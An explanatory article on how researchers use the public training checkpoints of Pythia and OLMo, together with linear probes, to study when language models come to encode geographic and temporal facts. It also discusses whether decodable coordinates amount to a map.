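# World-State Representations Across the Public Checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

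## Pythia, OLMo and what is meant by a world-state representation

Pythia and OLMo are families of language models whose developers published the training text and many checkpoints of each model, along with the finished models. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at a known point in training. A model suite is a family released with its data and checkpoints. Most companies release only the last copy of a model, if they release any. With the whole series of checkpoints, researchers can study how a model developed, and in particular when it began to encode facts about the world that its training text describes.

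Public checkpoints let a researcher estimate when in training a model comes to encode a fact such as where Nairobi is. The researcher loads an early checkpoint, feeds it the names of a few thousand cities and records the internal activity that each name produces. The researcher then uses most of the cities to fit a simple formula that turns this activity into latitude and longitude, and tests the formula on the rest, including Nairobi. The formula should fail on the model before training, but at the last checkpoint it may place Nairobi somewhere in East Africa. Running the same test on the checkpoints in between shows roughly when the change came. Because the training text is also public, the researcher can count how often the word "Nairobi" had appeared by then.

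### Pythia

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for studies of this kind. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe models of eight sizes, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents, for a total of 16 models.

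At each training step, the training program computes the model's predictions for a batch of text, measures the errors and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so each step covers 2,097,152 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. Every Pythia model went through 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

The Pile is a curated mixture of 22 sources. On EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, the developers sort them into five rough groups: academic writing such as arXiv papers, internet text such as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), prose such as Project Gutenberg's books, dialogue such as YouTube subtitles, and a miscellaneous group that includes GitHub code and the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models trained on slightly less than one full pass. Biderman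 and colleagues therefore urge anyone who wants to count words in the training data to use their data loader, which reproduces the exact batches. The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes.

Within each version of the Pile, all eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same sequence, called the data order. At step 20,000 the smallest and largest models have trained on the same 42 billion tokens, so a difference between them cannot come from one having more text about Kenya. The models still differ in more than size. The peak learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights, is about eight times higher in the 70-million-parameter model than in the 12-billion one. Depth also does not rise steadily with size, since the 410-million model has 24 layers and the 1-billion model has only 16.

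The developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the random starting weights at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The close spacing at the start is useful because some changes happen very early. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to right and wrong word forms ("I love books." against "I love book.") and finds that in Pythia the preference for the right form starts to grow by about 100 million tokens. That is around step 48, between the checkpoints at 32 and 64. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of more than a billion tokens.

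Older studies may use the first version of Pythia, before EleutherAI retrained the whole suite. That version lacks step 0 and the ten early checkpoints, and its models have different names, so "Pythia-19M" in an old paper is today's 70-million-parameter model. Each of the 16 models comes from one training run, with one set of random starting weights and one data order. EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* page lists 45 further runs of small Pythia models with other seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

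### The three generations of OLMo

OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Biderman and colleagues put consistency across Pythia's sizes ahead of performance, whereas Ai2 wanted models that were fully open and competitive with contemporary models such as Meta's Llama 2. Ai2 has changed the training recipe with every generation of OLMo.

In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released one model with 1 billion parameters and four variants with 7 billion, which differ in architecture, optimizer and hardware. The training text came from Dolma, a corpus of 2.67 trillion tokens, of which 82% are from Common Crawl web pages and just over 0.1% from Wikipedia. They report 2 trillion training tokens for the 1-billion model and 2.46 trillion for the main 7-billion one, but Ai2's model page gives 3 trillion for the smaller model. They used the same shuffled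 order for every run, changing it only when a run began a second pass, and anyone can reconstruct each batch from the released files. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 4 billion tokens, and Ai2 counts more than 500 for each base model in its announcement, also titled *OLMo*.

OLMo-2's training has stages that use different data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 later added one with 1 billion. The first stage, pretraining, takes at least 90% of the computation and uses a 3.9-trillion-token mix, over 95% of it from the web. The second and much shorter stage, mid-training, uses selected web pages, academic and encyclopedic text, questions with answers, and synthetic mathematics problems, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. A jump in a representation at the boundary between the stages could therefore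 come from the change in data or the change in the learning-rate schedule.

Mid-training also complicates what counts as the final model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Walsh and colleagues ran the second stage three times from the same starting point, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different random order, and averaged the resulting weights. For the two larger sizes, they averaged four runs, three of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. The final model at these three sizes is therefore not a checkpoint from any single training run, and a curve that ends with it switches from a single run to an average at its last point. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* card, the developers also tried three data orders for the 1-billion-parameter model, but kept one result without averaging.

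Comparisons across OLMo model sizes have to be made in tokens rather than steps, because the larger models train on more tokens per step. According to Ai2's code repository, *OLMo*, the first stage of training ends at step 1,907,359 for the 1-billion-parameter model (4.0 trillion tokens), step 928,646 for the 7-billion model (3.9 trillion) and step 596,057 for the 13-billion model (5.0 trillion). These are about 2.1, 4.2 and 8.4 million tokens per step, respectively.

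In the same repository, Ai2 promises a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps. The 1-billion-parameter run has fewer than that near its start, so Ai2 published a separate release, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, or about 78 billion tokens. Ai2 made these checkpoints afterwards by loading the original step-0 weights and training again. Large training runs do not repeat exactly even from the same weights, so the rerun is close to the original run but not identical. Apart from step 0, the two releases share only steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, where researchers can check how far the runs diverged.

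The 7-billion-parameter model has no such supplement. Its first public checkpoint comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), which compares OLMo-2 with recordings of human brain activity. Pythia has ten checkpoints before that point.

OLMo-3 was trained in three stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, and a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion. They then trained both on 100 billion tokens of midtraining data. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, web pages fall to 28% of this data, while code and mathematics together reach 39%. The developers ran this second stage twice for the 32-billion model and merged the results. The third stage uses long documents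 to increase the amount of text the model can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. Ettinger and colleagues say they released all their intermediate checkpoints, but Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found none near the point where a preference for correct word forms would begin. If OLMo-3 resembles Pythia here, that point is around step 24 of 1.4 million.

| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Main corpus | Tokens in the main stage | Later stages with other data | Checkpoints in the main stage |
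|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources | 0.3T | None | 154: step 0, powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 |
| First OLMo | 1B, 7B | Dolma, 82% web | 1B: 2T (3T on the model page); 7B: 2.46T | None | Every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | OLMo-mix-1124, over 95% web | 4.0T, 3.9T, 5.0T, 6.06T | Mid-training, 50B to 300B per run | Stated as at least every 1,000 steps; sparser early in the 1B run, which has a separate early release |
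| OLMo-3 | 7B, 32B | Dolma 3 Mix: web, PDFs, code | 5.93T, 5.5T | Midtraining, 100B per run; long documents, 50B or 100B | All, according to Ai2; none found from the earliest phase |

M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

The difference in scale matters when comparing results from the two families. Pythia's entire training run covers only as many tokens as the first 8% of OLMo-2 7B's main stage, or the first 5% of OLMo-3 7B's. Halfway through training is therefore 150 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 or 3 trillion for the OLMo models. Researchers also seldom use every available checkpoint. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used 27 of Pythia's 154, and the brain study used ten from OLMo-2 7B, which leaves wide gaps in which a representation can form unobserved.

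### Stored knowledge and in-context state

A world-state representation is activity inside a model from which an observer can recover a fact about the described world, such as a location, a date or a property of some entity. That world may be real or fictional, such as the kitchen in a short story. The definition deliberately requires only that the fact be recoverable. It does not specify how the model arranges the information or whether the model uses it.

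Such facts can come from stored knowledge or from the prompt. Stored knowledge is what the model learned from its training text and keeps in its weights. The prompt "Nairobi" contains no latitude, so if the city's position can be decoded from the model's activations at that word, the information must have come from the weights. In-context state is a fact stated or implied only in the current prompt, such as the key's location in "The key is in the red box. Anna moves the key to the blue box." The training text doesn't determine where this key is. Training can teach the model a procedure for tracking keys and boxes, but the model has to work out the answer for each prompt.

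The distinction between stored knowledge and in-context state changes what a checkpoint study looks for. With stored knowledge, a researcher can test whether places mentioned often in the corpus become recoverable earlier in training than places mentioned rarely. In-context state has no comparable frequency to count if the experimenter shuffles the keys and boxes so that no pairing is more common than another, so the researcher looks for when the model learns the procedure for tracking state. Understanding an ordinary sentence often requires both stored knowledge and in-context state. To understand "She flew from Nairobi to Oslo and needed a coat when she landed", a reader must track where the traveller is now and know something about Norway's climate.

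### Where a model could hold such a fact

Neither kind of fact is a training target. Pythia and OLMo learn by next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training lowers the average of

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. The loss is small when the model gave that token a high probability. Coordinates appear nowhere in it. They can still matter indirectly, because text about Nairobi tends to continue with Kenya, Mombasa or the Rift Valley, and activity that reflects where the city lies could make those continuations easier to predict. Plain word association could do much of the same work.

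Both families are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. For each token the transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. This running sum is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding $h^{(0)}$, which depends only on which token it is, and layer $l$ updates it as

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

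The term $a^{(l)}$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m^{(l)}$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. In-context state depends on attention, because the vector at the last word of the prompt about Anna can reflect the blue box only if attention carried that information forward. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a learned vector for each vocabulary token and converts the resulting scores into next-token probabilities.

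The vector has 512 entries in the smallest Pythia model, 5,120 in the largest and 4,096 in OLMo-2 7B. OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers, so each token produces 33 vectors, counting the embedding, and a researcher has to choose among them. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the tokenizer splits a name into two pieces, only the second piece's vector can reflect the whole name. Studies of places therefore usually record vectors at the last token of the name or after it.

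### The linear probe

The simple formula in the Nairobi example is a linear probe, a linear model that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from a network's internal activity. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. For a number such as latitude the usual choice is ridge regression. Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector for city $i$ and $y_i$ its latitude. The probe predicts $\hat{y}_i = w \cdot x_i + b$, with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ chosen to minimise

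$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. If we subtract the averages from the vectors and the latitudes, then stack the results as a matrix $X$ and a column $y$, the solution is $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A second probe of the same form predicts longitude, but the longitude scale is awkward in the Pacific, where Fiji and Samoa are close together on the globe but about 350 degrees apart on the scale.

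The penalty is needed because the vectors are long. With 4,096 weights and only 3,000 cities, a probe without a penalty could generally match any set of latitudes exactly, including invented ones. Researchers choose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ by trying several values on cities set aside for the purpose. Because a probe can fit even invented latitudes, they judge it only by its score on held-out cities. A fact is decodable when a probe recovers it on held-out examples.

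For numerical targets that score is usually R-squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where the sums run over the held-out cities and $\bar{y}$ is their average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1. Guessing the average for every city scores 0, and a probe that does worse than this scores below 0. High values can sound more precise than they are. If the latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an R-squared of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 8 degrees, or nearly 900 kilometres, which is enough to move Nairobi into Ethiopia.

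When the property is a category, such as which box holds the key, the probe is a linear classifier and the score is its held-out accuracy, which must be compared with chance. With four boxes used equally often, guessing gets 25%. If the red box holds the key in 60% of the prompts, a probe that always answers "red" gets 60% without recovering anything. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, a study of Pythia and OLMo-2, balanced their two-way labels so that chance is 50%. Small test sets also make a weak result harder to distinguish from chance. One of their sets has 320 prompts, few enough that random guessing will quite often score 54%. They also fitted probes to shuffled labels, where there is nothing to find, and these stayed below 56%.

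The same study has useful controls. He and colleagues mostly kept prompts that share a noun or a pair of names on the same side of the split, to stop the probe from succeeding by recognising words from its training examples. They also fitted probes to random numbers, to the bare tokens of the prompt and to the model at step 0. The step 0 control is needed because an untrained network already produces different vectors for different words, so if the wording of a prompt reveals the answer, a probe can beat chance before the model has learned anything. Pythia and OLMo-2 1B have public step 0 checkpoints. For OLMo-2 7B, a researcher would have to draw new random weights by the published recipe, and these would differ from the weights the run started with.

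A probe can show that information is readable from a model's activations without showing that the model uses it to predict the next token.

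## What it shows that a map or timeline can be decoded from a model

Before researchers can say when a map forms in Pythia or OLMo, they have to decide what counts as one. Suppose a probe's R-squared for latitude rises from 0.1 to 0.7 during training. The model may have learned to arrange places by location. But the same curve could appear if the model learned only which country each place is in, and the probe, which is trained on the true latitudes, learned a latitude for each country.

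### Gurnee and Tegmark's study

Most work on this question goes back to *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) by Gurnee and Tegmark. They collected six datasets of names and titles with known positions or dates, ran each one through a model and recorded the residual-stream vector at its last token in every layer. They then fitted ridge probes to predict the position or date from these vectors. They used Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six finished Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. The table gives R-squared on held-out items for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, 60% of the way through the layers.

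| Dataset | Items | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
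| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Scores were lowest for New York, as Gurnee and Tegmark expected, because many of its schools, churches and bridges are obscure. Nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher than linear ones (0.926 against 0.911 on world places for the largest model). Asking the model for the latitude and longitude made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. A study that compares checkpoints should therefore keep the prompt fixed.

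Pythia did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia was trained on less text (300 billion tokens, against 2 trillion for Llama-2), and ran their remaining experiments on Llama-2 alone. Barenholtz later probed one model from each family on the same data (*World Properties without World Models*, 2026). Pythia-2.8B scored 0.74 on coordinates, against 0.87 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.70 on year of death, against 0.78. These two models also differ in size, corpus and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on more text.

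### Countries or coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves described how a probe could draw a map that the model doesn't have. Imagine that the model marks each country $c$ with its own direction $u_c$, that these directions have length 1 and are all at right angles, and that a place's vector contains the direction of its country. The probe can then choose the weights

$$w = \sum_c \bar{y}_c \, u_c ,$$

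where $\bar{y}_c$ is the average latitude of the places in country $c$. Every Kenyan place gets Kenya's average latitude and every Norwegian place gets Norway's. But in the model's own activity, Kenya is exactly as far from Tanzania as from Norway. The probe learned the geography from its labels.

A probe that recovered only each place's country would score very well. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor that always guesses the average position of a place's true country would reach an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any Llama-2 model. For historical figures, the true century alone gives an R-squared of 1.00 to two decimal places. A high R-squared on randomly chosen held-out places is therefore not evidence that a model has a map rather than a list of countries.

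To separate the two, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country at a time when fitting the probe, then used the probe to predict where that country's places are. If countries were unrelated labels, a probe fitted without Kenya would not have learned Kenya's direction, and its predictions for Kenyan places would be no better than guesses. They scored each prediction by its proximity error. For Nairobi, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to Nairobi's true position than Nairobi's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 with the country included to 0.164 with it left out. For US states it rose from 0.121 to 0.188, and for New York's boroughs from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from guessing.

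The probes tended to place a country left out of their training in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own geometry and that the probe memorises the conversion to latitude and longitude. They conceded that features shared by countries across borders could produce the same pattern. For example, a feature shared by Swahili-speaking countries could lead the probe to place an unseen Kenya closer to Tanzania even if the model had no coordinates.

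Leaving a century out of the probe's training data raised the timeline error only from 0.115 to 0.119. That test is easier, because for most centuries the probe can interpolate between the centuries on either side.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used a method that gives the probe less to memorise. They took the vectors that commercial embedding models output for whole texts, subtracted a few early examples from a few late ones to define a time axis, and ranked the other texts along it. This recovered much of the chronological order, and a similar procedure recovered geographic order. If each year were an unrelated label, an axis defined by the early and late texts would not put the texts between them in order. Gradual changes in vocabulary could still explain this order.

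Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that training checkpoints might show whether a model organises its separate "is in country X" features into one coherent geometry at an identifiable point or gradually.

### From decodable coordinates to a map

The argument that a model has a map runs through four claims:

1. A probe recovers the coordinates of places that it was not fitted on.
2. The arrangement goes beyond what simple word statistics already contain.
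3. The model's activity reflects distance, and not just membership of countries or regions.
4. The model uses the arrangement when it predicts text.

Gurnee and Tegmark established that coordinates are decodable, and nobody seriously disputes it. The other claims need separate evidence.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define "learned" and "causal" world models. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the network's input. They call it "causal" if its state predicts some aspect of the output, with interventions as evidence. They concluded that more work would be needed to call Gurnee and Tegmark's result a learned world model, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography. A transformer receives tokens rather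 than these counts, so the definition doesn't apply exactly. The practical test is to measure how well the map or timeline can be decoded from the counts alone.

A map that can be decoded from a model may be only a small part of what the model's activity encodes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated points in a square and passed smooth functions of their positions through a network with random, untrained weights. A linear probe recovered the positions almost perfectly when the network had only about 100 units. The researchers then tried to predict a network's activity from the positions. The ordinary probe scored close to 1 in all three networks they compared, but the R-squared for this reverse prediction was 0.99 in a wide network trained to report position with a strong penalty on large weights, 0.78 without the penalty,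 and about 0.2 in the random network.

The simulation doesn't imply that an untrained Pythia model would contain a world map, because the simulated inputs already varied smoothly with position, whereas the spelling of a name like "Nairobi" hardly depends on location. But once training has given neighbouring places similar vectors, later layers do receive inputs that vary smoothly with position, and a high probe score is then a poor measure of how much of their activity is organised by geography. Kutluozen and colleagues applied their tests to vision models, so the corresponding figures for Pythia and OLMo are unknown.

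### How far word associations get

Barenholtz tested the role of word statistics directly by replacing the language model with static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector computed from the words that occur near it in a corpus. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, which discards their order, and used no network to process the name. The data, split and type of probe were the same as Gurnee and Tegmark's. Probes on three widely used sets of vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) reached an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death.

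The words that appear around a place's name in text carry a good deal of information about where the place is. In GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", while the names of western places are closer to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". The names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican".

Averaged word vectors don't distinguish one London or Washington from another. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors trained on Wikipedia, each belonging to one identified article. The results below cover only the places and figures that have such a vector.

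| Representation | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Order within countries (correlation, latitude / longitude) | Figures: R² | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
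| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R-squared on places and beat it on dates. They have an advantage, because they come with the right place already identified and from the same encyclopedia as the data. The match on places also depends on the measure, since Pythia's median error is half that of the entity vectors. R-squared gives large errors heavy weight, so Pythia probably puts most places closer to their true position but a few on the wrong side of the world.

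Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage over averaged word vectors comes mostly from choosing the right country or century. Within countries every representation orders places poorly, and within centuries the correlation never exceeds 0.14. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, the R-squared for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the detail the probe added within countries made its predictions less accurate on average.

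One of Barenholtz's own analyses gives more support to the map. It removes from the activations everything that a linear function can predict from the country, then fits a new probe to what remains. The new probe's R-squared is almost zero, but it orders places within countries much better than the original did. For latitude, the within-country correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama-2-7B and from 0.20 to 0.47 in Pythia-2.8B. This is probably because only about 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so fitting it does little to reduce an ordinary probe's error. The models therefore hold more local geography than the ordinary score suggests, and most of it remains when Barenholtz also removes what the GloVe vectors can predict. However, large countries such as the United States weigh heavily in this correlation, and the new probe could be using facts such as "is in Texas"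 there, just as the original uses "is in Kenya" on the world map.

In another test, Barenholtz left out whole continents, and all the probes did worse than guessing the average position, with an R-squared of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. This is a very hard test, because a probe trained without the Americas has almost no far-western longitudes to learn from. If a model arranges the world on a curved surface, a straight-line formula fitted to one part of it will also be wrong elsewhere. The failure is evidence against a flat, evenly scaled map, but not against every kind of map. When a whole period was left out of the timelines, the transformers did somewhat better than the word vectors, with 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B against −0.11 for GloVe.

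### Why word statistics contain maps

It may seem odd that counting words should produce geography at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation. Let $P_{ij}$ be how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ how often each appears at all. The association score

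$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would give, and negative if less often. Methods such as Word2Vec roughly look for vectors whose dot products $w_i \cdot w_j$ reproduce these scores, keeping the strongest patterns first. Karkada and colleagues assume that for words on a common scale, such as months, years or places, the score depends only on how far apart the two are. In Wikipedia this holds well for months and years.

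Months make a small example. Let the score be $3 - d$, where $d$ is the number of months between two months the short way round the year. January scores 3 with itself, 2 with February and December, 0 with April and −3 with July. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Because the pattern is the same from whichever month one starts, the matrix of scores breaks down into waves around the year. A wave with $k$ cycles per year has strength

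$$\lambda_k = \sum_{s=0}^{11} M(s) \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k s}{12}\right),$$

where $M(s)$ is the score of two months $s$ steps apart. This gives $\lambda_1 \approx 14.9$, $\lambda_3 = 2.0$ and $\lambda_5 \approx 1.1$, and all the others are zero. Each wave comes as a cosine and a sine, so the yearly wave alone supplies two dimensions and 83% of the total strength. In those two dimensions, month number $m$ has the vector

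$$w_m \approx 1.58 \,\bigl(\cos 30^\circ m,\; \sin 30^\circ m\bigr).$$

This is a circle with the months in calendar order and July opposite January. The dot product of January and February is 2.2, close to their score of 2, and the dot product of January and July is −2.5, close to their score of −3. Adding the weaker waves closes these gaps and bends the circle out of its plane. The calculation needs only scores that fall as months get further apart, not a calendar.

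Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve, and in Wikipedia embeddings this curve has kinks at the two world wars. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated the strongest patterns from distances alone and found similar ones in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. A linear probe can read coordinates from these wave patterns because a sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. For a two-dimensional map, the squared error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the number of dimensions the probe may use, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that as they allowed their probes more dimensions, the rank order of the predictions improved much faster than R-squared.

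Karkada and colleagues erased all the associations between months, and the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to restore it, but number words were not. Karkada and colleagues expect the same for geography, though they ran this experiment only on months.

If the theory is right, "word association" and "map" are partly overlapping explanations. Associations that weaken with distance put Kenya closer to Tanzania than to Norway, which unrelated country labels would not do. Static word vectors would then hold a blurred map learned from the training text. However, the proofs apply only to word embeddings. The evidence for language models is a resemblance, and for places it comes from 48 very common names. Barenholtz's 39,585 places include many rarer ones,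 and in that set GloVe vectors have almost no geographic order within countries.

### Whether the model uses the map

To test whether a language model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers change the model's activations and observe its output. Static vectors can't show whether the model uses that information.

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons (units in the feed-forward network) whose activity closely tracks position or date. One neuron in Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its activity at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19", and this changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. They also switched off a neuron that tracks location and looked for the passages where prediction worsened most. Nearly all of the worst ten were about Europe,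 such as one describing Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. So the model uses this neuron, but the neuron may mark Europe as a region without being part of a coordinate system.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited place representations more directly in GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it prompts saying that a city "is located in the country of", with the country left blank. Halfway through the layers, they shifted the city's vector so that a probe would read its coordinates either more accurately or less accurately. Making the coordinates more accurate raised the share of correct answers by only 0.0018, while making them less accurate brought that share close to zero. Chen and colleagues think the effects were uneven because the model was already near its best. But moving a vector 80 steps away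 from the right answer may push it far outside the range that later layers can handle, which would damage almost any prediction. They report a comparison with random changes for a related task, but not for this one.

In that related task, they trained a separate classifier to predict the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When they moved Tokyo's coordinates to those of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. A model with only country labels would show much the same changes, so this is weaker support for a map than it looks. In that model, the probe's direction is the weighted sum of country directions given earlier, so a push towards the south-west strengthens the labels of south-western countries. An edit that moved a place within its country and changed the answer to a question about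 the place's neighbours would be better evidence.

Other interventions concern space described in the prompt. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) added directions for relations such as "above" and "left" to the activity of a Llama-3.2 model, and report in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* that the model uses them in its predictions. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), switching off the most important spatial features cut accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks, while switching off unrelated ones made almost no difference. Models can evidently use spatial representations, but these experiments test in-context state, and a model could track that a cup is above a table without having a map of Africa.

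### What each reading predicts about training

If decodable geography comes mainly from word associations, it should appear early and improve gradually. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learn simple statistics, such as which pairs of words tend to appear together, before more complicated ones. The broadest patterns are also the strongest, so continents should separate before countries, and countries before provinces. Places that appear often in the corpus should become decodable before rare ones.

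The least certain of these predictions is that broad patterns form before fine ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model of training in which a reweighted loss makes all the patterns form at the same time. This sort of theory also builds on exact results that assume a squared-error loss, but Pythia and OLMo were trained with a different loss.

Because the training data is public, a researcher could run a more direct test by computing static embeddings from exactly the text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint, then probing both the embeddings and the model. Where probe performance rises together for the two, the model's probe may be picking up only word associations. If the model later pulls ahead, the gap would show when it began to encode something more, though Barenholtz's results suggest that part of the gap would come from identifying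 which place a name refers to.

If labels later turn into a geometry, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggest, the sequence would be different. A classifier should be able to name a place's country well before a probe can locate a country left out of its training data. The proximity error for left-out countries would stay near 0.5 for a while and then fall, perhaps quickly. R-squared on a random split might not change when this happens, because country labels alone can raise it to 0.96. A checkpoint study that reports only this R-squared can't show whether a sudden reorganisation happened. To do that, it would have to repeat the test with left-out countries, and the measure of order within countries, at every checkpoint.

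A model might start using its map later in training than the map can first be decoded. Coordinates could be decodable for billions of training tokens before editing them changes any answer, and we could detect this delay only by repeating the edits at successive checkpoints.

Checkpoints can also test the suspected reason for Pythia's low scores, which is that it trained on too little text. If that is the reason, OLMo-2 7B should score close to the finished Pythia 6.9B when it reaches Pythia's total of 300 billion tokens, early in its main stage, and its scores should then keep rising towards Llama-2's level. The comparison would be imperfect because the two models train on different corpora, and Pythia's learning rate has fallen by the end of its run while OLMo-2's is still high at that point. But it would hold the size roughly constant and follow one model as the amount of text grows.

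## How researchers date the formation of a representation

Fitting a probe at every checkpoint produces a curve of scores over training. Researchers date the formation of a representation to the point in training when a measure they choose passes a threshold they choose, so two researchers can study the same model and correctly report different dates.

### Three dates from one curve

Researchers usually look for one of three points:

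- the first rise, where the score is measurably above a baseline such as chance
- the halfway point, where the score has covered half the distance from the baseline to its final value
- the arrival, where the score is close to its final value, for example 90% of the way there

Suppose a probe has to tell which of six boxes holds a key, so that guessing scores 0.17. The numbers below are invented.

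| Training tokens | 2B | 8B | 20B | 67B | 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The probe's accuracy first rises at 8 billion tokens. It first passes the halfway point, 0.43, at the 20-billion-token checkpoint and the 90% mark, 0.647, at the 67-billion-token checkpoint. All three are correct dates for the representation's formation, though the last comes after more than eight times as many tokens as the first.

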